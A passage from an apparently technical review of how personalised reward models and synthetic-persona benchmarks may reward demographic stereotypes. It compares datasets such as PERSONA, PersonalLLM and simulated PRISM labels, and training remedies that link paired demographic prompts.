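The researchers excluded personas that relied on stereotypes, which should reduce the most obvious clichés. But they also excluded personas that seemed contradictory, and a careless reviewer might reject a 90-year-old who likes shell commands as contradictory. For the medium and hard levels, they dropped pairs when annotators agreed too little. This removes unreliable labels, but it could also favour pairs that are easy to judge because annotators share a stereotype.

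Castricato and colleagues ran a separate human check with 80 people and 20 personas. Each person played one persona and chose between responses to 10 questions, with instructions not to use their own preferences. The researchers compared the majority choice for each persona with GPT-4's choice, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.6 would mean the two agreed on 80% of questions, and a kappa of 0.8 would mean 90%. The values for GPT-4 were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, though according to the paper, two other models agreed with people more closely.

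This is good evidence that GPT-4 interprets a persona much as strangers do, but it can't reveal a stereotype that GPT-4 and the strangers share. Dong and colleagues compared strangers' guesses with real respondents' answers and found that the guesses were often wrong. PERSONA has no real respondents, so this check isn't possible there.

Another result suggests that PERSONA doesn't mainly reward clichés about age. In a writing test, language models did best when they first summarised the parts of the persona relevant to the question, and these summaries left out age and lifestyle more often than other attributes. If the judge had mainly rewarded clichés about age, leaving age out should have lowered the scores. The summaries could still contain stereotypes about religion, occupation or politics.

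### Simulated preferences for real people

Later work applied the same procedure to real profiles. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes each user's taste as a mixture of a few tastes shared across users. Learning these shared tastes required many people's opinions of the same pair of responses, which PRISM lacked because its participants had separate conversations.

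They therefore simulated the missing opinions. Qwen 2.5 7B rewrote an existing response to suit a randomly chosen PRISM participant, using prompts adapted from PERSONA. GPT-4o then used the profiles of 50 participants to predict which of the two responses each would prefer. Repeating this for 2,262 questions produced about 110,000 labels.

This version has several advantages over PERSONA. The profiles include what participants wrote about their values and how they wanted an AI to behave, along with their age, religion and ethnicity. Different models wrote and judged the responses. Because 50 simulated participants judge each pair, the tailored response can lose.

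The labels are still guesses about what real participants would choose. The best AI judge in the earlier tests on PRISM was right about 73% of the time. If GPT-4o was no more accurate here, over a quarter of the labels are wrong. The new pairs may be easier to judge, since one response was written to differ from the other, but we can't tell without the participants' own choices.

With 10 of a user's choices, the new method's responses beat unpersonalised ones 80.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% for responses based on instructions the participants had written themselves. Because the choices were simulated and a language model decided which response won, the method's advantage may partly come from learning the preferences that language models attribute to these participants.

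Shenfeld and colleagues tested their approach on 28 volunteers, who preferred its responses to GPT-4o's 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The test used a separate dataset, in which each simulated user had two stated traits, such as liking concise and formal responses, and no demographic group. The result supports training on simulated users with explicit preferences, at least for the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who took part, but it doesn't validate the simulated PRISM labels. The researchers call for a large dataset in which real people judge the same responses.

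### Users without a demographic group

It is also possible to simulate users without describing them at all. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, created users by combining ten existing reward models in different proportions. The score that user *i* gives to response *y* to question *x* is

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{i,b}\,r_b(x,y),$$

where $r_b$ is the score from reward model *b* and $w_{i,b}$ is its weight for that user. Suppose a user has a weight of 0.8 on a reward model that puts the gentle explanation ahead by 2 points, and 0.2 on another that puts the commands ahead by 2. The user's margin is then 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 in favour of the explanation.

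The simulated users have no age, gender or race, so a scorer can't gain points by stereotyping the user's group. For the same reason, the benchmark can't test whether a scorer would follow a persona's request when it conflicts with a stereotype. The reward models may also have learned biases about the people mentioned in a response, and every simulated user would inherit some mixture of these biases.

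Zollo and colleagues compared their users with 500 written personas, each placed in the prompt of the same trained reward model. Each user or persona chose the best of eight responses to every question. A majority of the written personas chose the same response on nearly 90% of questions, compared with about half of questions for the users built from mixtures. This suggests that the reward model made little use of the persona descriptions, whether stereotypical or not.

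Greater variety isn't necessarily more realistic, because Zollo and colleagues can increase or reduce it by changing how they draw the weights. They also compared the simulated users' survey answers with those of the US public and found a similarity of 0.839, where 1 is a perfect match. But they used the same simulated population for every demographic group, so the comparison doesn't test whether any one simulated user resembles a real person, and they don't claim that it does.

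| Benchmark | Source of persona | Source of label | Human check | Counter-stereotypical split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA | Census records, sampled traits and details from GPT-4 | Tailored response assumed to win | 80 people playing 20 personas | None reported |
| Simulated PRISM labels | Profiles of real participants | GPT-4o's prediction | None for these labels | None reported |
| PersonaFeedback | 20 real profiles, expanded and screened | Majority of nine people playing the persona | Part of the labelling | None reported |
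| PersonalLLM | No written persona | Weighted scores from ten reward models | Comparison with public opinion surveys | Not applicable |

None of the three benchmarks with written personas reports how well a scorer would do when given only the persona's demographic attributes. There is fairly strong evidence that PERSONA and the easy level of *PersonaFeedback* contain shortcuts, but it is only plausible that they reward demographic stereotypes. PERSONAMEM-V2 separates stereotypical preferences from anti-stereotypical ones, though it relies on labels assigned by GPT-5.

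### How much must users disagree?

A benchmark can measure personalisation only if users want different responses. Suppose a share *d* of users prefers the less popular response in each pair. A scorer that always picks the more popular response is right for the other $1-d$, so personalisation can add at most *d* to accuracy. If 90% of users agree on each pair, even a perfect personalised scorer can gain only 10 percentage points.

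Careless or inconsistent choices reduce this further. If a recorded choice differs from the user's real preference with probability *e*, a perfect personalised scorer reaches an accuracy of $1-e$. The gap between it and the scorer that always picks the popular response is

$$(1-e) - \big[(1-d)(1-e) + d\,e\big] = d\,(1-2e).$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $e = 0.1$, the gap is only 8 points. In a test with 400 independent comparisons, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 2 points, so a method that achieved a quarter of the possible improvement would be hard to distinguish from one that achieved none.

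A benchmark whose users disagree overall can still reward stereotypes if they disagree mostly between groups rather than within them. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of 72-year-olds and 24-year-olds, and 70% of the older users and 30% of the younger ones want plain steps, while the rest want commands. Users are evenly split overall, so a scorer that ignores who they are gets 50%, and one that uses only their age gets 70%. Now suppose a language model simulates these users, and every simulated 72-year-old asks for plain steps while every simulated 24-year-old asks for commands. The overall split is unchanged, but the scorer that uses only age now gets 100%.

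PERSONA can't directly measure such disagreement because each tailored response has a label from only the persona for whom GPT-4 wrote it. The simulated PRISM data has 50 opinions on each pair, so a researcher could compare disagreement within and between age groups. But the result would reflect GPT-4o's assumptions unless real participants judged some of the same pairs.

### Do simulated users resemble real ones?

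Researchers often leave this question open. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies, including PERSONA, that used personas with language models. Only 35% discussed in their main text whether the personas were representative, and 43% targeted a general population without specifying it further. In 60%, the experimental setting was entirely artificial and unlikely to reflect how people use language models. The review measures what researchers reported, so it can't show how many of the personas were inaccurate. It also covers uses for which representativeness matters less, such as imitating film characters.

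*The Persona Fidelity Gap* compared simulated users with real people and found large differences. It used data from about 268,000 Amazon reviewers to represent tastes as points in a mathematical space, then placed simulated users in the same space. Basing a persona on a real reviewer's history made the simulated tastes much more realistic than inventing the persona freely, but the simulated users still covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the range of real preferences. Within groups, the simulated users' tastes had an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users.

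The same simulations ranked individual products with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. A benchmark that reported only this figure would not have shown how alike the simulated users were. The study concerns products rather than an assistant's responses, but role-played labels could have the same weakness, because high agreement on individual pairs doesn't show that simulated users differ from one another as real people do.

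Simulations can make opinions too divided as well as too uniform. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, collected 29 tests in which 2,073 people had chosen between designs for websites, apps and other products. They had GPT-4.1 simulate the participants, usually from a summary of the whole audience. The distributions of simulated and real choices differed significantly in 44% of 78 tasks, and the most popular design was the same in only 53%. On average, the simulated votes were more evenly divided than the real ones.

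With the newer GPT-5.2, the most popular design matched in 65% of tasks, but this improvement wasn't statistically significant. The discrepancies persisted when the researchers changed the type of persona or removed its details. Judging images may be harder for these models than judging text. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which supplied the data and runs a platform for testing designs on people, so independent replication would help.

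*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* found that, across whole populations, biases in generated personas could cause significant errors in US presidential election forecasts and opinion surveys. None of these comparisons tested PERSONA, *PersonaFeedback* or the simulated PRISM labels. They weaken the assumption that a plausible persona will have realistic preferences, but they don't show that the errors in those benchmarks follow demographic stereotypes.

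### The case for synthetic personas

Synthetic personas can be useful even when they aren't perfectly realistic. Researchers can put the same questions to the same simulated users whenever they change a model, whereas real participants may be unavailable or may have changed their minds. Zollo and colleagues argue that collecting detailed human feedback at every stage of development is impractical. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, an image collection that includes 120 breeds of dog. Few people need software that can tell those breeds apart, but progress on ImageNet still carried over to practical uses.

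Cost and privacy matter too. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* acknowledges that detailed data about real people is expensive to collect and difficult to share, and that it often lacks subjective qualities. Its researchers criticize how personas are generated, but they released about a million of them and want more rigorous methods rather than an end to the practice.

Synthetic personas help separate stereotype matching from preference conditioning mainly because the tester controls them. A tester can vary age and request independently, which is hard to do with real users, and can take the label from the request instead of guessing what older people like. Synthetic personas are therefore more trustworthy when the correct answer follows from a stated preference than when someone has to infer it from the persona's group.

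## What reduces stereotype matching, and at what cost?

If a persona's age still changes the score margin after the user has asked for terse commands, a developer can change how training uses the scores or what the scorer reads about the user. The best evidence on training comes from Demir and colleagues, who measured differences between demographic groups directly. Studies of what the scorer reads have mostly measured improvements in prediction accuracy, which stereotypes can also produce.

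### Linking the two prompts during training

Demir and colleagues changed how the assistant learned from the reward model's scores, but not the reward model itself. The own-prompt bonus therefore remained in the scores, and the remedies had to counteract it. Ordinary GRPO never compares the answers written for a woman with those written for a man. Each of the four remedies adds such a comparison for pairs of prompts where the difference should not matter.

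Response matching penalises the assistant when the two prompts, followed by the same text so far, lead to different probabilities for the next word. The penalty applies even to differences between "he" and "she", but it didn't keep stereotypes out. The answer described earlier that credited women with stronger empathy came from an assistant trained this way. On average, that assistant's next-word probabilities under the male and female prompts were almost identical (a divergence of 0.007, where 0 is a perfect match). But a small difference is enough to put a phrase about gender inclusion into one answer, and the rest of the answer builds on it.

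The other three remedies compare scores. Let *x* and *x′* be the female and male versions of a prompt, *y* an answer to *x*, and *y′* an answer to *x′*. A fixed rule, $\tau$, swaps the demographic words in an answer, turning "The female patient… She can call" into "The male patient… He can call", but leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged.

Reward symmetrization gives each answer the average of its scores under the two prompts:

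$$r_{\text{pair}}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x,y) + r(x',\tau(y))\big]$$

Any constant that the reward model adds under either prompt raises every average by the same amount, so it cancels out. Averaging lowers the score of an answer that does well only under its own prompt, but that answer can still win. In an example from Demir and colleagues, an answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both. Averaging cuts its lead from 5 points to 1, but training still favours the answer that suits only one group. Using the lower of each answer's two scores would reverse the order, 2 against 5, but the constants would then affect the result again.

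Reward expectation matching penalises a difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]\big)^2$$

This penalty does harm when the reward model adds a constant to one group's scores. Suppose an assistant gives women and men exactly the same answers, but the reward model adds 2 points to every score under the male prompt. The average scores might be 5 for women and 7 for men. To shrink that gap, the penalty would push the assistant toward worse answers for men and better ones for women, which would create a difference in quality that wasn't there before. The real reward model did add a constant of about 0.24 points under white and male prompts.

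The last remedy, transformed reward expectation matching, scores both sets of answers under the same prompt:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

In the same example, the averages would be 5 and 5 under the female prompt and 7 and 7 under the male prompt, so there would be no penalty. But the method still compares only averages. If gentle explanations and terse commands both scored 5, an assistant could give one to women and the other to men without penalty.

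### What the training remedies achieved

After the assistants had trained for 1,000 steps, three language models judged their open-ended answers. The judges rated ordinary GRPO lowest on all four criteria and transformed matching highest. The assistants also failed in different ways.

| Training | What it compares across the two prompts | Typical remaining failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Nothing | Stereotypes, different advice and tone, remarks about the group |
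| Response matching | Next-word probabilities | Short demographic phrases, after which the answers drift apart |
| Reward symmetrization | Each answer's scores, by averaging them | Whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary on race or gender |
| Reward expectation matching | Average scores, each under its own prompt | Different advice, and identity-based framing for one group |
| Transformed matching | Average scores under the same prompt | Mostly unrequested commentary or disclaimers |

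Demir and colleagues suspect that the commentary persisted under symmetrization because it scored well under both prompts. Averaging cannot remove a habit that the reward model scores highly in every version of a prompt.

The reward model was nearly neutral before training, and its bias grew during training under every remedy. After transformed matching, it still scored answers written for the group in the prompt 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than answers written for the other group, which corresponds to a 60% to 73% chance of being preferred. For every group, this gap was smaller than after ordinary training but much larger than at the start.

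How well a remedy appears to work also depends on the test. On BBQ, the multiple-choice test that Elle used, even ordinary GRPO looked less biased than the starting model, although its open-ended answers had become worse on every criterion. Response matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but fell well behind in open-ended answers, so a developer who used only the quicker tests might have chosen it.

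The methods seem to reduce general quality only a little. On prompts unrelated to people, they all ended with similar scores. But those scores came from the same reward model that had guided the training, so they would not reflect any loss of quality that this model doesn't detect. Doubling the strength of the correction in transformed matching further shrank the racial and gender gap in yes-or-no decisions, but it also lowered the reward, the judges' ratings and accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment.

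### When race or gender should change the answer

Teaching the assistant to ignore gender everywhere would worsen its answers about sex-specific health risks. Demir and colleagues therefore ran further experiments that included prompts whose correct answers depend on the attribute. They applied symmetrization or transformed matching only to the pairs that should receive the same answer, and trained on the rest as usual.

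On the prompts where the attribute mattered, the judges' ratings fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to their starting level under both remedies. Assistants trained with either remedy still used demographic information when they needed it, about as often as those trained with ordinary GRPO. In a multiple-choice test, ordinary GRPO and symmetrization gained accuracy during training on questions that required different treatment for different groups, but lost accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment. Transformed matching kept its early accuracy on the equal-treatment questions but stayed below the other two methods on the rest. In a separate test of yes-or-no decisions, the gap between groups in these mixed runs grew to the same size under all three methods, so neither remedy helped.

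The approach also depends on the labels, because a wrong label would train the assistant to ignore something relevant. In the laptop example, a developer could pair "I am 72. Just give me the commands" with the same request from a 24-year-old and label age as irrelevant. That label is easier to defend than it would be if the user hadn't said what kind of answer they wanted. Nobody has tested the method on age, though, and the swapping rule would need more than a list of words, because it doesn't change names or indirect cues. An answer that mentions the user's grandchildren, for example, would still read as written for an older person.

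### Showing the judge a person's own record

Another approach is to give the scorer examples of the person's past choices instead of a demographic description. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI judges. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 comparisons between responses, on either helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. Four language models then predicted each annotator's choices after seeing one to eight of that person's earlier judgments.

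Examples improved the judges' predictions only slightly on average. Without them, the judges matched the annotators 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, where guessing would score 33.3%. With examples, they averaged 48.0% and 51.0% across all set-ups. The examples helped more when they included the annotator's spoken explanation of each choice. In the set-up that He and colleagues recommend, with eight such examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. These explanations took about five times as long to collect as logs of clicks and reading time, but the logs tended to make predictions worse.

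To test whether the examples conveyed something personal, He and colleagues replaced them with other annotators' judgments. Accuracy with the person's own examples was 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness. Part of the helpfulness gap may arise because the wrong examples lowered accuracy, as with scrambled profiles. The judges scored 47.1% on helpfulness with other people's judgments and 49.6% with no examples, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of comparisons.

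A simpler method, predicting that each annotator would always give their own most frequent label, did about as well as the judges did with the examples. The simple method was 1.9 points better on harmlessness and the judges were 4.2 points better on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant. The judges may therefore have learned little more than how often a person says "neutral". They also correctly predicted only 36% to 37% of the choices in which an annotator disagreed with the majority. Predicting the majority's choice would get none of these right, but random guessing would get a third.

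He and colleagues measured accuracy, not reliance on stereotypes, and none of their conditions used a demographic description. The most relevant comparison is still from Zhang and colleagues, who found that on difficult PRISM pairs, earlier choices raised a small judge's accuracy by about four points and demographics raised it by one. A record without demographics removes the most direct route for a stereotype, but a model may still infer a user's group from the topics they write about.

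### Showing less of the profile

Shorter profiles may also help, because a model can misuse every extra detail. *Less Is Personal* presents a method that adds a user's past records to the prompt one at a time and stops, sometimes before adding any, when another record is unlikely to be worth its length. A small controller learns to make these decisions from three quantities: how much the profile helps predict what the user wrote or chose, how much more it helps than similar records from other people, and how many words it adds.

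The tests covered six tasks, such as rating products and writing headlines, with language models that write or classify. The method beat eight other ways of selecting records and used 44% less profile text than the strongest of them. With fixed-length profiles, quality peaked at five records. At ten records, the profile made the output worse than no profile in 31.7% of cases, up from 23.2% at five.

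The experiment also replaced the chosen records with other people's. In the table, quality is an index set to 100 for the user's own profile. The gain is how much a profile raises the log-probability of the user's real answer, per word fragment, compared with no profile.

| Records in the prompt | Quality | Gain over no profile |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 100.0 | 0.041 |
| Another user's, matched on content | 99.1 | 0.024 |
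| A random user's | 98.5 | 0.012 |
| Whole profile from another user | 98.0 | 0.005 |

Matched records from another user produced 59% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from relevant examples rather than information specific to the user. The gain fell further when the whole profile came from someone else, probably largely because its subject matter was less relevant.

These replacements test whether a profile is specific to the user, not whether the model stereotypes. The records were past actions, so the controller had no age or gender to leave out. If a developer added age to the candidate records, the controller would keep it whenever it improved predictions enough, which an accurate stereotype would do. The comparison with other users would remove a user's age only if someone else's age worked just as well.

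### Writing the preferences down before judging

A system can first turn a user's records into an explicit statement of what the user wants, instead of choosing among them. In *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026), a trained generator writes a checklist of criteria for the reward model to use, and training gives more weight to criteria that separate the responses a user prefers from those they reject. Seo and Lee report better accuracy, better personalised responses and robustness on unfamiliar data, but none of these results measures reliance on stereotypes.

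A checklist makes stereotyping easier to find. If the list for the 72-year-old includes "avoids terminal commands" although the user has asked for them, a reviewer can see the mistake before the scorer uses it. A tester could also delete the age and check whether the criterion disappears. But listing a stereotype doesn't correct it, and a scorer that follows its checklist closely would apply the stereotype more consistently than one with only a slight bias toward it.

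*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model can infer such a description for 50 famous people, whose views are easier to check than an invented user's. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, read examples of responses that suited a person and wrote two paragraphs about that person's background and preferences. The researchers compared these with a reference description that GPT-4 wrote knowing the person's name. The word overlap was 0.23 with the right person's reference and 0.22 with a random person's, so Zephyr's descriptions were almost entirely generic. GPT-4's inferred descriptions were slightly more specific, at 0.29 against 0.26.

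Without further training, putting the reference description before a question helped more than putting the person's name there, which suggests that a model benefits from having preferences spelled out even when it may know the person. Training on many personas with inferred descriptions worked better than prompting, especially on topics where people's preferences clash, and it spread the gains more evenly across people the model had not seen. These tests measured how the language model ranked and wrote responses, and did not include a separate reward model.

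The dataset is poorly suited to measuring a reduction in stereotyping. GPT-4 proposed the people as examples of categories, such as Bernie Sanders for liberals, and then labeled which responses each would prefer. Human annotators agreed with 78% of those labels. People chosen because they typify a category are likely to hold its typical views, so a model could score well by inferring the category and ignoring the individual.

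### Training on people who defy expectations

One remedy is to train language models to answer as people whose views may not fit their background, such as a climate activist who opposes closing coal plants because of worries about the electricity grid. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*. Their method, QuirkyMind, represents a persona both as ordinary text and as a numerical summary of its meaning. Over a simulated conversation, training moves the model's internal representation toward the person's true answer and away from the other options. A separate step trains the model to put that answer into words.

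Chu and colleagues tested the method on answers from respondents to the American Trends Panel, a large survey of US adults. Across seven topics, a Llama model's accuracy rose from 28.8% with a plain prompt to 40.7%, and two other models improved by a similar proportion. On religion, Llama's accuracy fell slightly, from 19.2% to 18.5%, and no model reached 20% with the full method, although the researchers describe the gains as most pronounced for politics and religion.

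The gain on politics, from 13.8% to 48.4% for Llama, may have come from training that moved the models from one default set of answers to a more popular one, rather than from the personas. Repeated scores across the models suggest this. With a plain prompt, all three models scored exactly 13.8%, as they would if each gave every respondent the same answers. With one turn of context, two of them averaged 30.5% with a standard deviation of 23.6 points, which is what one run at 13.8% and another at 47.2% would produce. The third model scored 47.2% with the full method.

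The direct measure of stereotyping is also discouraging. Chu and colleagues scored how much the generated text exaggerated group stereotypes on a second dataset, made up mostly of personas without such conflicts. QuirkyMind scored 0.862, compared with 0.725 for ordinary fine-tuning, and was slightly less accurate (97.6% against 99.9%). Its text was much more varied and more distinctive to each persona, but making it more distinctive may also have made it more stereotyped. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that a single internal representation may not be enough for highly contradictory people in long conversations, that their data is mostly Western, and that they studied only fixed backstories. Like the probe steering described earlier, the method changes a model that generates answers, and its effect on a reward model is unknown.

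### Better rankings, same responses

Most of these remedies count as successes because a system predicts choices more accurately. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether such gains carry over to the responses that users receive. They used personalised reward models to guide an assistant while it wrote. At each step, the assistant considers its most likely next word fragments and picks the one with the highest value of

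$$\log \pi(v \mid \text{text so far}) + \lambda\, r(\text{text so far}, v),$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant's own probability for fragment *v*, *r* is the reward model's score for this user, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. This is cheaper than training a separate assistant for every user.

In one test, Rezk and colleagues compared titles generated for researchers' abstracts with the titles the researchers had written. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter assistant. Overlap is the share of words in common, from 0 to 100, and the examples in the last row are titles from the user's earlier choices, selected for relevance.

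| Guidance | Accuracy at ranking titles | Overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.5 |
| Reward model pooled across users | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE, a personalised reward model | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRE-Alt, the same model trained differently | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Examples in the prompt, no reward model | – | 48.9 |

Two reward models produced equally good titles even though their accuracy differed by almost 20 points. One of the most accurate models produced the worst titles on average, though its results varied widely between runs. Across all the methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and overlap was slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.15. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, simply showing examples to the assistant worked best. On PRISM, a reward model trained on data pooled across users ranked responses more accurately than every personalised one.

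The pooled model preferred the titles it had guided to unguided ones 99.9% of the time, even though its guidance had barely improved their overlap with the authors' titles. Using the reward models to evaluate their own guidance would have hidden how small the improvement was.

The result may depend partly on this way of guiding an assistant. Most reward models learn from complete responses, but here they had to score unfinished ones. A model designed to score fragments did no better, though Ma and colleagues found a modest positive correlation with best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning. Rezk and colleagues also used small reward models and judged whether a title suited its author by word overlap, which is a crude measure. Neither study measured stereotyping.

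Still, a gain in ranking accuracy like PAFO's for people with unusual preferences doesn't guarantee that they will receive better responses, and neither does a smaller effect of age on the margin between two fixed answers. A repaired reward model might correctly rank the terse commands above the gentle explanation for the 72-year-old who asked for them. But an assistant trained on its scores could learn to give an answer that no test pair contained, such as the right commands followed by a reminder to ask a younger relative for help. If the reward model scored that answer highest, the result would look like an improvement when measured by its scores.
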